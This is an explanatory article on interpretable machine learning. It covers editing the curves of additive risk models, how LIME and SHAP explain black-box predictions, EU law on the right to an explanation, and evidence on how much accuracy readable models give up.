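A histogram under the curve can reveal a change in how staff measured something. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a review at a German hospital where two senior physicians and a developer inspected 85 graphs in four hours. They noticed that the laboratory had changed its procedure for a blood-clotting test in 2019, so the five curves for that test no longer applied. They found problems in 33 graphs and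 removed 18, including all five pair terms, whose clinical meaning they could not work out. The model had an AUC of 0.681 before the developers added the pair terms and 0.680 after the review, so removing 13 single-input curves barely changed the AUC. On a measure better suited to rare outcomes, the score fell from 0.130 to 0.119, within the study's margin of error.

### Six ways to correct an effect

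| Remedy | What the developer does | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the curve | Replaces its values over a chosen range | No other curve, though the average prediction may shift |
| Smooth the curve | Replaces a jagged line with a smoother one | No other curve, but real jumps disappear too |
| Force its direction | Forbids the curve to fall, or to rise | Nothing if done after training; during training, correlated inputs may take over the effect |
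| Remove the input | Deletes it and retrains | The curves of all correlated inputs |
| Reweight the data | Counts some past cases more than others and retrains | Potentially every curve, and how well stated risks match actual rates |
| Change the label | Retrains the model to predict another outcome | Potentially every curve, and the meaning of the score |

To correct for the missing heart rates, Chen and colleagues edited the curve so that the whole range from 38 to 125 had about the same level as a recorded 0, since the patients with a 0 were the ones with normal rates. This assumes that risk is the same throughout the range. Collecting the true heart rates would be better, but hospitals can rarely go back and do that. The edit matters only if the hospital starts to record normal rates, because no patient will fall in the faulty range if staff keep entering 0.

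Smoothing suits curves with many small fluctuations. Räz (2025), in *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, trained an explainable boosting machine on Swiss records to predict long-term unemployment. Five of its curves had sharp spikes that an expert on the data judged to be artifacts. A jobseeker whose former income fell on a spike would have received a score that no caseworker could justify. Räz fitted a smooth line through each curve, which lowered the AUC modestly. The broad pattern for income remained, with risk rising up to about 4,000 francs, falling up to about 6,000, and then rising again. Smoothing can't repair the asthma effect, because a yes/no input has no curve to smooth.

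Forcing a direction works well for the patients over 100. It is a poor choice for inputs such as body temperature, where both low and high values are dangerous, unless the developer can apply a different direction to each end of the curve.

### Why deleting asthma can make things worse

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients and a model with two inputs, asthma and whether the patient owns an inhaler (the numbers are invented):

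| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8,800 | 968 | 11% |
| Inhaler only | 200 | 28 | 14% |
| Asthma only | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Both | 800 | 48 | 6% |

To keep the arithmetic short, the model adds percentage points instead of log-odds. The formula that fits all four rows exactly is

risk = 11 − 8 × asthma + 3 × inhaler

The hospital deletes asthma and retrains. The model can now separate patients only by inhaler. Of the 1,000 patients with one, 76 died, or 7.6%. Of the 9,000 without one, 974 died, or 10.8%. The new formula is

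risk = 10.8 − 3.2 × inhaler

Owning an inhaler used to add 3 points. It now subtracts 3.2 because 80% of inhaler owners have asthma and received intensive care, and the effect of that treatment has moved to the inhaler input.

If the hospital instead changes the asthma weight from −8 to 0 and does not retrain, the inhaler keeps its old weight. The predictions compare as follows:

| Patient | Original | Asthma deleted, model retrained | Asthma weight edited to 0 |
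|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11% | 10.8% | 11% |
| Inhaler only | 14% | 7.6% | 14% |
| Asthma only | 3% | 10.8% | 11% |
| Both | 6% | 7.6% | 14% |

Deleting the input barely helps most asthma patients. It also nearly halves the predicted risk for the 200 people who own an inhaler for another reason, whose predictions were correct before.

Retraining with a rule that asthma may never lower the risk has the same result as deleting the asthma input, because the best weight the rule allows is 0. Retraining on only the 9,000 patients without asthma gives the same formula as the edit, 11 + 3 × inhaler. Caruana and colleagues list removing the asthma patients as a possible repair for a neural network, but the model then learns nothing from those patients about any other input.

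The hospital could also reweight the data, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model. To raise the death rate of patients with both asthma and an inhaler from 6% to 14%, it would have to count each of their 48 deaths about 2.6 times. Someone must first decide that 14% is the right figure, so reweighting relies on human judgement as much as the edit does, and that judgement is harder to see in the finished model. If the records show who received intensive care, the hospital could instead give more weight to asthma patients who did not. But those patients probably had milder cases, so the model might still understate the risk.

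Caruana and colleagues also list relabeling every asthma patient as a death as a possible repair, to reflect the care they received. In this example, that would raise these patients' predicted risk to about 100%. Predicting "died or needed intensive care" for all patients would be more sensible, but the score would no longer be a risk of death, and it would partly reproduce doctors' past decisions about whom to treat.

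Editing a curve can introduce new errors. Software for additive models usually shifts each curve so that its average over all patients is zero. The asthma graph would then show −7.2 for patients with asthma and +0.8 for everyone else. A doctor who sets only the −7.2 to zero leaves asthma patients 0.8 points below the others. Setting both values to zero treats the two groups alike and keeps the average prediction at 10.5%, but the predicted risk for patients without asthma is then 0.8 points too low. Setting both to +0.8 gives the predictions in the table, with an average of 11.3%.

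The edit works this well only because the original model assigned the whole treatment effect to asthma. Real software may assign part of it to the inhaler or to a pair term, such as asthma with age. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) notes that an effect can move between an input's own curve and its pair terms without changing any prediction, unless the software separates the two. Explainable boosting machines include a step that separates them, but anyone who edits the asthma curve should still check the heat maps that include asthma.

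### GAM Changer and later editing tools

Changing a curve used to require programming. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a free tool that lets doctors and other experts do it in a web browser. Users load a trained additive model with a sample of cases, open a curve and select part of it. They can drag that part up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it with the part to its left or right, set it to zero, or make it rise throughout while changing it as little as possible. One panel recalculates accuracy for everybody, for the people in the selected range, or for a subgroup such as women. Another shows how the affected people differ from the rest.

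A physician on the team used the tool on a model trained on 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis. The model's temperature curve peaked at 96°F, but a child at 96°F is in no more danger than one at 95°F, so the physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors first wait to see whether medicine brings the fever down. The physician levelled the dip, fearing that a child could die because their temperature fell inside it. The physician also raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure, even though many such readings are probably measurement errors, because a needless alarm seemed less harmful than a missed case of sepsis.

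The team then edited the pneumonia model. They set the effect of asthma to zero and gave patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger ones. The age edit affected 28 people in a sample of 5,000 and turned two correct predictions into false positives, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. This small change is weak evidence about whether the edit is safe, because the edit affects so few people and the sample came from the training data. The panel on affected people was more informative, because it showed that most of them were women.

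Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance there, but the paper has no results from patients. They also gave GAM Changer to seven data scientists, who each tried it on a loan model for about an hour. All seven gave it the top rating for enjoyment, though they had volunteered through the website of a related software library. Räz later tried GAM Changer on the Swiss model and could not get it to store the edits properly.

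More recent work applies the same idea in other fields. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) edits an explainable boosting machine that detects certain storm clouds in satellite images, changing which combinations of inputs count as a detection. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) first trains the most accurate model it can, then lets experts add or remove terms, accepting some loss of accuracy.

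*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) gives the most detailed procedure. Its model predicts where an earthquake will make wet ground slide sideways, using data from 7,291 sites in the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The model gave a lower risk to sites with very shallow groundwater, which contradicts physics. The training data had only 21 such sites, and the ground had moved at two of them.

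The researchers marked the parts of the groundwater curve that made physical sense, fitted a smooth curve that only rises or only falls to those parts, and used it for the whole range. They did the same for the strength of shaking, and drew a simple step by hand for distance from a river. For each pair term, they added the two corrected curves to make a new heat map, rescaled it to the old map's range, and replaced only those cells of the old map that differed from the new one by more than 40% of that range. For groundwater and shaking, this changed about 12% of the cells.

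These edits made the model less accurate on sites held back from training. The AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.80, and false positives rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of all sites, while missed cases hardly changed. The edits corrected 56 wrong predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong.

### Does an edit replace the data with an opinion?

One of the data scientists who tried GAM Changer worried that anyone could add "whatever relationship they want" to a model. In the loan exercise, participants treated the same pattern differently. The model predicted that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little. Five of the seven participants found this plausible, since people without debts may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised these applicants' score anyway. One argued that other inputs already covered inexperience, and the other did not want to punish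 people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first.

Experts can also be too quick to explain what they see. The German team (Hegselmann and colleagues) noticed that they tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and that they trusted the model more when a curve was hard to understand. Almost every curve had some flaw, so they removed a curve only if the flaw was clear and affected many patients. They expect that another team would have made different choices.

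In the asthma case, Caruana (2022) argues in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited model is right for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual treatment. But a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that treatment, and the records can't show this for asthma patients because nearly all of them were treated. For the hospital, leaving the weight at −8 is therefore also a judgement, and a worse one than setting it to 0. Zero is still only a cautious guess, since Caruana and colleagues say that asthma patients who stay out of hospital have a much higher risk than others.

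A record of edits can't show that such guesses are right, but it lets reviewers see exactly what to dispute. GAM Changer saves every change with a time and a note on the reason, lets users return to any earlier version, and requires them to confirm each edit before they save the model. The participant who worried about arbitrary edits liked this record and thought it would help with writing documentation for auditors.

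Tests on held-out data are useful for some edits and misleading for others. If the hospital in the example tests its edited model on more of its own patients, 6% of those with asthma and an inhaler will die, not the predicted 14%. The edit will look like a mistake because the test data contain the same treatment effect. Treatment can't explain the errors in the edited Christchurch model, because nobody treated the ground. One site 90 metres from a river shook hard but did not move, which the original model predicted correctly and the edited one did not. Although the edited model is so far less accurate, Hsiao and colleagues prefer its reasoning and suspect that the original was making up for missing information about soil type. They may be right, but showing this would require adding the soil data or testing both models on another earthquake.

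The best test of the asthma edit would use outcome data unaffected by treatment. Caruana and colleagues point out that withholding or randomising care to collect such data is usually unethical. Hospitals can still record who received which treatment and when, and check whether risk falls where treatment increases, as Lengerich and colleagues did for creatinine. This check can support the explanation for a strange curve, but it does not give the exact risk of an untreated patient.

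### Putting the corrected model back into use

Editing a single weight can change many decisions. Suppose the hospital in the example admits everyone with a predicted risk above 12%. Using the original model, it would admit the 200 patients who own an inhaler but have no asthma. With the edited model, it would also admit the 800 who have both, for a total of 1,000. Before switching, the hospital should list the patients whose decision changes, have doctors read a sample of their files, and check that it has enough beds. If it doesn't, it will have to raise the threshold, and it should check which patients would then no longer be admitted.

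The hospital also has to repeat the edit each time it retrains the model. Once the corrected model is in use, the hospital admits more asthma patients, treats them well and records few deaths among them. A model trained on those new records will learn again that asthma lowers the risk. The hospital needs to keep the edit and the reason for it with the training instructions, and check the weight on the inhaler input in every new version.

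## Keeping the complex model and explaining it instead

With extra variables from patients' records, the reweighted fall-risk tool reached an AUC of 0.91, while XGBoost, which nobody can read, reached 0.94. To keep the extra accuracy, the hospital could have chosen XGBoost and used separate software to show nurses which inputs raised each patient's score.

The ethical case for keeping a complex model is that patients may gain more from a correct prediction than from a readable one. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. The practical case is that some explanation software only needs to run the model, without access to its internal workings, so an agency can replace the model and keep the explanations in the same format.

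Many developers already keep a complex model and explain its predictions. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, a guide for clinical researchers, describes choosing the best model first and then interpreting it with SHAP or LIME. *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Falls* applies SHAP to a complex model for older hospital patients, so that staff would see each score with the main reasons for it. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals, who considered even a transparent system a liability if it lacked accuracy and legal compliance.

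### How LIME and SHAP explain one prediction

Suppose the housing agency has a black box that gives these probabilities of an overpayment (the numbers are invented):

| | No job change | Job change |
|---|---|---|
| Declared on time | 8% | 12% |
| Declared late | 20% | 48% |

The claimant declared late and changed jobs, so the prediction is 48%. A real black box might have hundreds of inputs and no such table.

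LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, approximates the black box near this claimant with a simple formula:

1. Make altered copies of the claimant's record, for example one without the job change.
2. Run the black box on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as it becomes less like the original.
4. Fit a short linear formula to the results, so that errors on the closest copies matter most.

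In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f is the black box, z is a copy and π(z) is its weight. The user also limits how many inputs g may contain.

With two yes/no inputs there are only four versions of the record. Suppose the original has a weight of 1, and every changed input halves the weight. The best formula is then

prediction = −2.7 + 28 × late + 20 × job change

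LIME therefore assigns 28 percentage points to declaring late and 20 to the job change. The formula gives this claimant 45.3%, not 48%, because a sum of two separate effects cannot reproduce the table. If all four versions had equal weight, LIME would instead assign 24 and 16 points.

SHAP takes the difference between a claimant's prediction and the average prediction, and divides it among the inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Suppose each cell of the table holds a quarter of all claimants. Then the average prediction is 22%. If we know only that someone declared late, the expected prediction is the average of 20% and 48%, or 34%. If we know only that they changed jobs, it is 30%.

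| Order in which we learn the facts | Credit for declaring late | Credit for the job change |
|---|---|---|
| Late declaration first | 34 − 22 = 12 | 48 − 34 = 14 |
| Job change first | 48 − 30 = 18 | 30 − 22 = 8 |
| Average | 15 | 11 |

The SHAP values are 15 and 11 points, and 22 + 15 + 11 = 48. For M inputs, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the expected prediction when we know only the inputs in S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out input i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software usually estimates the result.

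Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing the credit has all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the exact prediction, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee the first property, as the 45.3% shows.

### An explanation that always agreed would be the model

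Rudin argues that no explanation can match a black box everywhere, because one that did would itself be the model, and the agency wouldn't need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and readers can't tell which cases those are. Ribeiro and colleagues largely accept that an explanation can't match the model everywhere, and aim only for accuracy near the case being explained. They tested their method, LIME, on simple models that used at most ten inputs for any prediction, and it found more than 90% of the inputs that mattered.

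This argument also applies to SHAP. Its contributions always add up to the prediction, but they don't show what would happen if an input changed. SHAP gives the job change 11 points, so the claimant might assume that the score would be 37% without it. It would actually be 20%, because declaring late matters much less for people who haven't changed jobs. The agency inspects files above 25%, so a claimant whose job change was a clerical error could wrongly conclude that correcting it wouldn't prevent an inspection.

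The agency could avoid this by running the black box again without the job change and reporting the 20%. That answer is exact, but it covers only one change.

Rudin concludes that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. This seems too strong for developers, who can use an imperfect explanation to spot a possible problem and then test the model directly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing but on only 57% of web pages from elsewhere. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. Online workers without machine-learning expertise then used LIME's output to choose words to delete. The workers spent an average of 3.6 minutes on each round, and after three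 rounds the retrained models did better on the web pages.

A claimant is in a weaker position, with one explanation and no way to run the model.

Readable models have a milder form of this problem. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations read directly from a decision tree or rule list can include conditions that make no difference. In the agency's rule list, for example, a claimant with a late declaration, a recent check and two job changes is inspected under the third rule. Someone reading down the list might cite the recent check as a reason, but if the check had been older, the second rule would have triggered an inspection anyway. Software can efficiently find and remove such conditions from trees and rule lists, and the claimant, who has the whole list, can also find them by hand.

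### Explanations that credit different inputs

An explanation can predict a black box's output well while relying on inputs the black box doesn't use. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, although it uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

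SHAP can produce the same kind of confusion, depending on its settings. Suppose a model uses only late declarations and predicts 30% for people who declared late and 10% for everyone else. Half of all claimants live in District B, where 80% declared late, compared with 20% elsewhere, so the average prediction is 20%. For a District B claimant who declared late, SHAP divides the 10 points above that average among the inputs. If it is set to treat the inputs as independent, it assigns all 10 points to the late declaration. If it is set to account for the correlation between district and late declaration, it assigns 3 of those points to the district, even though the model doesn't use it.

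The average prediction is 20%, so there are 10 points to divide. Software often treats the inputs as unrelated and gives all 10 points to the late declaration. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP without that assumption. Knowing only that someone lives in District B raises the expected prediction to 26%, so the district gets 6 points if we learn it first and none if we learn it second. Averaged over the two orders, the late declaration gets 7 points and the district gets 3, although the model never uses the district. The first split shows what the model does with its inputs, and the second shows how learning each fact changes the prediction we expect. A claimant who received the second would reasonably but wrongly complain that the agency had counted their address against them.

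Explanation methods often conflict in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

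Readable models can conflict too, as with the four additive models that had almost the same AUC but different curves for race. But each curve correctly described its own model, so once an agency has chosen a model, there is no further dispute about how it uses race. With LIME and SHAP, the dispute can continue after the agency has chosen its model.

### Errors in the inputs

Rudin also objects that a complicated model with an explanation gives people more chances to make mistakes. Typing errors in COMPAS's many inputs, for example, have sometimes changed bail decisions. This is mainly an argument against long lists of inputs. The child-welfare model in Colorado was linear, but no screener could have checked all 461 of its inputs in ten minutes.

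Explanations can expose some faults in the data. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number helped to predict the diagnosis, and LIME would have listed the number among the reasons. Rudin accepts that an explanation would also have revealed that a neural network for chest x-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which one type of machine printed on its images.

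A list of the largest contributions hides errors that make a person look average. Suppose the average time at the current address in an agency's files is 60 months, and a clerk enters 60 for a claimant who has lived there for 120. For a linear model with unrelated inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, so the wrong entry contributes 0 and drops off the list. The correct entry would have lowered the log-odds by 0.02 × 60 = 1.2. An agency that uses SHAP should therefore show claimants every recorded value, including those with no apparent effect.

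### Turning explanations back into predictions

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (September 2026) tested whether an explanation contains enough information to reproduce a model's predictions. They calculated SHAP values for many training cases. For each input, they sorted the cases into about 20 groups by the input's value, averaged the SHAP values in each group and joined the averages into a curve. To predict a new case, they read one number from each curve and added these numbers to a constant. They did not adjust the curves to improve the predictions, so any success had to come from the explanation.

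They did the same with LIME and with two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average prediction when every case has the same value of one input. An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot adds up the small changes in prediction as an input moves through its range, using only cases already close to each value. The black-box figure below is an average over four kinds of model, including neural networks and random forests.

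| Predictor | AUC for the real outcome |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model with smooth curves (splines) | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from PDP | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results "lean the other way" from Rudin's position. The black box was more accurate than the readable spline model, and the SHAP explanation conveyed nearly as much about the outcome as the spline model did. An organisation could therefore keep the more accurate model and lose little of what a readable one would have shown. Selbæk and Hammer add that the results don't settle the debate, because their test doesn't measure whether people can audit or contest a decision.

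The study used 13 public datasets, but AUC applies only to the eight with a yes/no outcome. Three of those are medical, covering breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease. The other five cover speech sounds, the biodegradability of chemicals, spam, and the quality of red and white wine. None of the eight involves benefits, loans or parole. The researchers left out a credit dataset because most of its columns were yes/no inputs, and their test can't distinguish between methods on such inputs.

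The comparison also leaves out the main reason for wanting a readable model, which is that people can see everything that affects its predictions. Across all 13 datasets, the predictor rebuilt from SHAP accounted for about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions. The other 20% still affects decisions, but the curves don't show it. The spline model's curves show everything that goes into its predictions. However, the spline model lacks terms for pairs of inputs, which an explainable boosting machine would include, so the gap of 0.017 may overstate how much performance a readable model has to lose.

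An explanation can score well on this test even if it credits the wrong inputs. A predictor rebuilt in the same way from the explanation that gave District B 3 points would account for 94% of the variation in the model's predictions, although the model never uses the district.

Some other ways of judging explanations are worse. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations and tested whether common quality measures scored them lower than the intact versions. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few inputs rated the intact version higher only about a third of the time. A hospital that used those measures to compare suppliers could easily choose the one with worse explanations.

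The researchers also found that the standard LIME software's output is easy to misread. When the model predicts a quantity, the software stores each weight twice, with opposite signs, and reading the more obvious copy makes every effect appear reversed. They caught the mistake and wrote an automatic test for it. Rudin had warned that anyone who adds an explanation to a black box then has two models to troubleshoot.

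### Using SHAP to improve a readable model

Developers can also use SHAP to help design a readable model, then deploy only that model. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues did this in *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models* (November 2026). They used the records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in the Lothian region of Scotland, 3.85% of whom had a fall or related injury within a year.

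Their readable model was a Cox regression, which multiplies a baseline rate of falling by a factor for each input. They measured performance with the C-index, the chance that, of two patients, the model gives the higher risk to the one who falls sooner. The C-index resembles the AUC but takes timing into account.

*Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, a preprint of the study from May 2026, describes the procedure. The researchers first trained a random survival forest, a black box that combines many decision trees to predict when an event will happen. They then used its SHAP values to suggest three kinds of change to the Cox model:

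- **Remove an input** if its SHAP values are close to zero.
- **Replace a straight line with a curve** if an input has clear SHAP values that hardly correlate with its own value. This happens, for example, when both low and high values raise the risk.
- **Add a term for a pair of inputs** if the SHAP values of one depend on the other. An irregular heartbeat generally lowered the predicted risk for people under 65 but raised it for older people.

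In the published study, the procedure removed 15 of 59 inputs. It added curves for age, frailty, body mass index and area deprivation, and let the effect of age vary with frailty, stroke, osteoporosis and one class of drugs. The C-index rose from 0.715 to 0.719 (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.001 to 0.007), which means the model correctly ordered about four more pairs of patients in every thousand. The number of parameters fell from 73 to 70.

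The benefit was larger when the researchers started with all 409 available inputs. The procedure removed 304 of them, and the C-index rose from 0.713 to 0.722 while the number of parameters fell from 423 to 129. The smaller model is much easier to check, though few doctors would check 129 parameters.

These gains over a plain Cox model are small. The researchers also compared their model with two standard alternatives, a Cox model with smooth curves and a penalised one with every possible pair term. SHAP's suggestions are worth the extra work only if they improve on those too. SHAP can also suggest too many terms. In the preprint, which used a somewhat different group of patients, adding 221 pair terms to the Cox model raised its C-index from 0.805 to 0.815, close to the forest's 0.820, but hardly anyone could have followed the resulting model. The published model has only four pair terms.

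The same approach can show that a model needs no pair terms. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) examined a forest that predicted breast cancer survival from 76 inputs. None of the 2,850 possible pairs was among the 76 most important terms, which supports using a Cox model that simply adds the inputs' effects. But in data on HIV patients, the forest combined a count of immune cells with a rating of how well patients could manage daily life, so adding a term for that pair might improve a Cox model.

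This use of SHAP avoids most of Rudin's objections. If SHAP credits the wrong input, the developer adds a useless term to the Cox model, and a test on new patients can show that it doesn't help. The patient's score comes from a formula that anyone can check. Rudin also accepts black boxes as a research tool, for example to find out how accurate a readable model should be.

### What the law requires

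European law gives people a right to an explanation but does not generally require a readable model. Rudin complained in 2018 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate or complete. The EU Court of Justice has since answered part of that question in a case from Austria, where a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

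The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The judgment, as quoted by datenschutz notizen, requires a clear account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises this as a duty to explain the procedure, not to disclose the algorithm, with closed proceedings where trade secrets are at stake.

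The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation that attributes the result to inputs the model never used. They don't settle whether a list of SHAP values is enough. The claimant who thought that correcting a job change would only lower the score to 37% would have struggled to use such a list to challenge the decision.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used for public benefits and credit scoring. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. People affected by certain decisions can ask for a meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A black box with a good enough explanation could meet both requirements. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission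 proposed delaying those for uses such as benefits and credit until as late as December 2027.

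## How much predictive performance a readable model gives up

European law mostly leaves an agency free to choose between a readable model and a black box with added explanations, so the choice depends largely on how many more mistakes the readable model makes. The examples so far suggest that it performs only slightly worse. The reweighted fall-risk tool reached an AUC of 0.91, against 0.94 for XGBoost, and Selbæk and Hammer's readable model scored 0.900, against 0.917 for their black boxes. The retrained child-welfare model lost an "almost negligible" amount of performance, but no figure was published.

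The statistician Leo Breiman thought in 2001 that simpler models normally predict less accurately, and he named this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman was comparing black boxes with models that were too simple. One was straight-line regression, which cannot capture how the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, though a curve in an additive model can. The other was the decision tree built by CART, Breiman's own method from 1984, which picks one question at a time and never checks whether a different tree of the same size would do better.

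### What an AUC gap means for people

An AUC gap of 0.017 means that the weaker model puts 17 more pairs of people in the wrong order out of every 1,000.

AUC measures how often a model ranks pairs of people correctly, so the number of wrong decisions has to be worked out separately. Suppose 200 of 1,000 jobseekers will become long-term unemployed, and an employment office wants to reach 160 of them. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.770 will also flag about 336 people who would have found work anyway, and a model with an AUC of 0.761 will flag about 349. The second model therefore leads to 13 more unnecessary appointments per 1,000 jobseekers, which may or may not matter to the office.

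The same gap in AUC can matter more or less depending on the rule for acting on the scores. A hospital system that contacts only the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores gains nothing from ranking the other 99.9% more accurately among themselves, although doing so raises the AUC.

### Why noisy outcomes leave room for readable models

Breiman also noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the *Rashomon set* as

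R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the collection of models the developer is considering, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the share of training cases that model f gets wrong, f* is the model in F with the fewest errors, and θ is a tolerance the developer chooses. If the best model gets 12% of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set holds every model in F that gets at most 13% wrong. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of F in this set. If 400 of 10,000 models qualify, the ratio is 4%.

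The more good models there are, the more likely one of them is simple enough to read. Semenova and colleagues argue that data about people tend to have many good models because the outcomes are noisy. Two claimants with identical records can differ in whether they were overpaid, and clerks make mistakes. The researchers cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong.

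Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes each model's errors more variable. Suppose clerks record the wrong outcome for a random 20% of files. A model that was wrong on 5% of files now appears to be wrong on 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%. The variance of a yes/no error is e(1 − e), where e is the error rate, so it rises from 0.048 to 0.177.
2. Greater variance makes performance on training files a worse guide to performance on new ones.
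3. The developer notices this on held-out files and switches to simpler models. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the data) selected shallower decision trees.
4. In the simpler collection, good models make up a larger share. The researchers found this on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. As trees get deeper, the number of bad ones grows much faster than the number of good ones.

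The second step rests on a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set of truly near-best models satisfies

true error − training error ≤ (2 / 3n) × log(|R| / δ) + √( (2σ² / n) × log(|R| / δ) )

where n is the number of training files, |R| is the number of models in that set and σ² is the largest error variance among them. With 1,000 files, 10,000 models and δ = 0.05, a variance of 0.048 allows a gap of about 4 percentage points between training error and true error. A variance of 0.177 allows a gap of about 7.

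Noise also narrows the differences between models. In the first step, a second model that was wrong on 8% of the files would now appear wrong on 24.8%. The gap between it and the better model shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.8, so with a tolerance of 2 points it joins the Rashomon set. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that developers have to simplify their models when data are noisy, even if a complex process produced the data, because a complex model would also fit the noise.

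None of this proves that a particular dataset has a readable model as good as its best black box. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) treats a large Rashomon set as a guarantee that simpler accurate models exist, but only "under suitable assumptions" and for one dataset and one collection of models. The main assumption is that the simple models can come close to the complex ones. If overpayments happened mostly to claimants with exactly one of two characteristics, a sum of two separate curves, one for each characteristic, could not capture that pattern, however noisy the labels were.

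A high ratio can also mislead because it compares each model only with the best one in the same collection. If every model were equally bad, the ratio would be 100%. The argument therefore depends on its third step, in which the developer tests simpler models on held-out files and finds that they do at least as well. An agency has to run that test on its own data.

Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems. Whether a photograph contains a chair is hardly random, and very complex networks do far better than readable models on images and language. Noise can also come from facts that an agency failed to record. If the agency starts to record them, outcomes become more predictable, and a complex model may start to predict better than a readable one.

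### Competitions and benchmarks

In an early public test in 2018, FICO released data on home-equity credit applications and invited researchers to build black-box models and explain them. A team that included Rudin submitted a readable model instead. It correctly predicted the outcome for 73.8% of applicants, compared with 73% for the best black box. That lead is small enough to be luck, so the result is best read as a tie on one noisy dataset.

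In most larger comparisons, the gap is small for tabular data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 training runs. They found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. A black box could still predict better on a given dataset, and an agency needs to know whether that is true of its own.

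Bell and colleagues questioned whether people understand readable models better in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). On two public-policy tasks, they measured how accurate the models were and how well people understood them. They found no direct trade-off between the two, partly because people did not consistently understand the supposedly readable models better. An agency could therefore give up some accuracy and gain little understanding.

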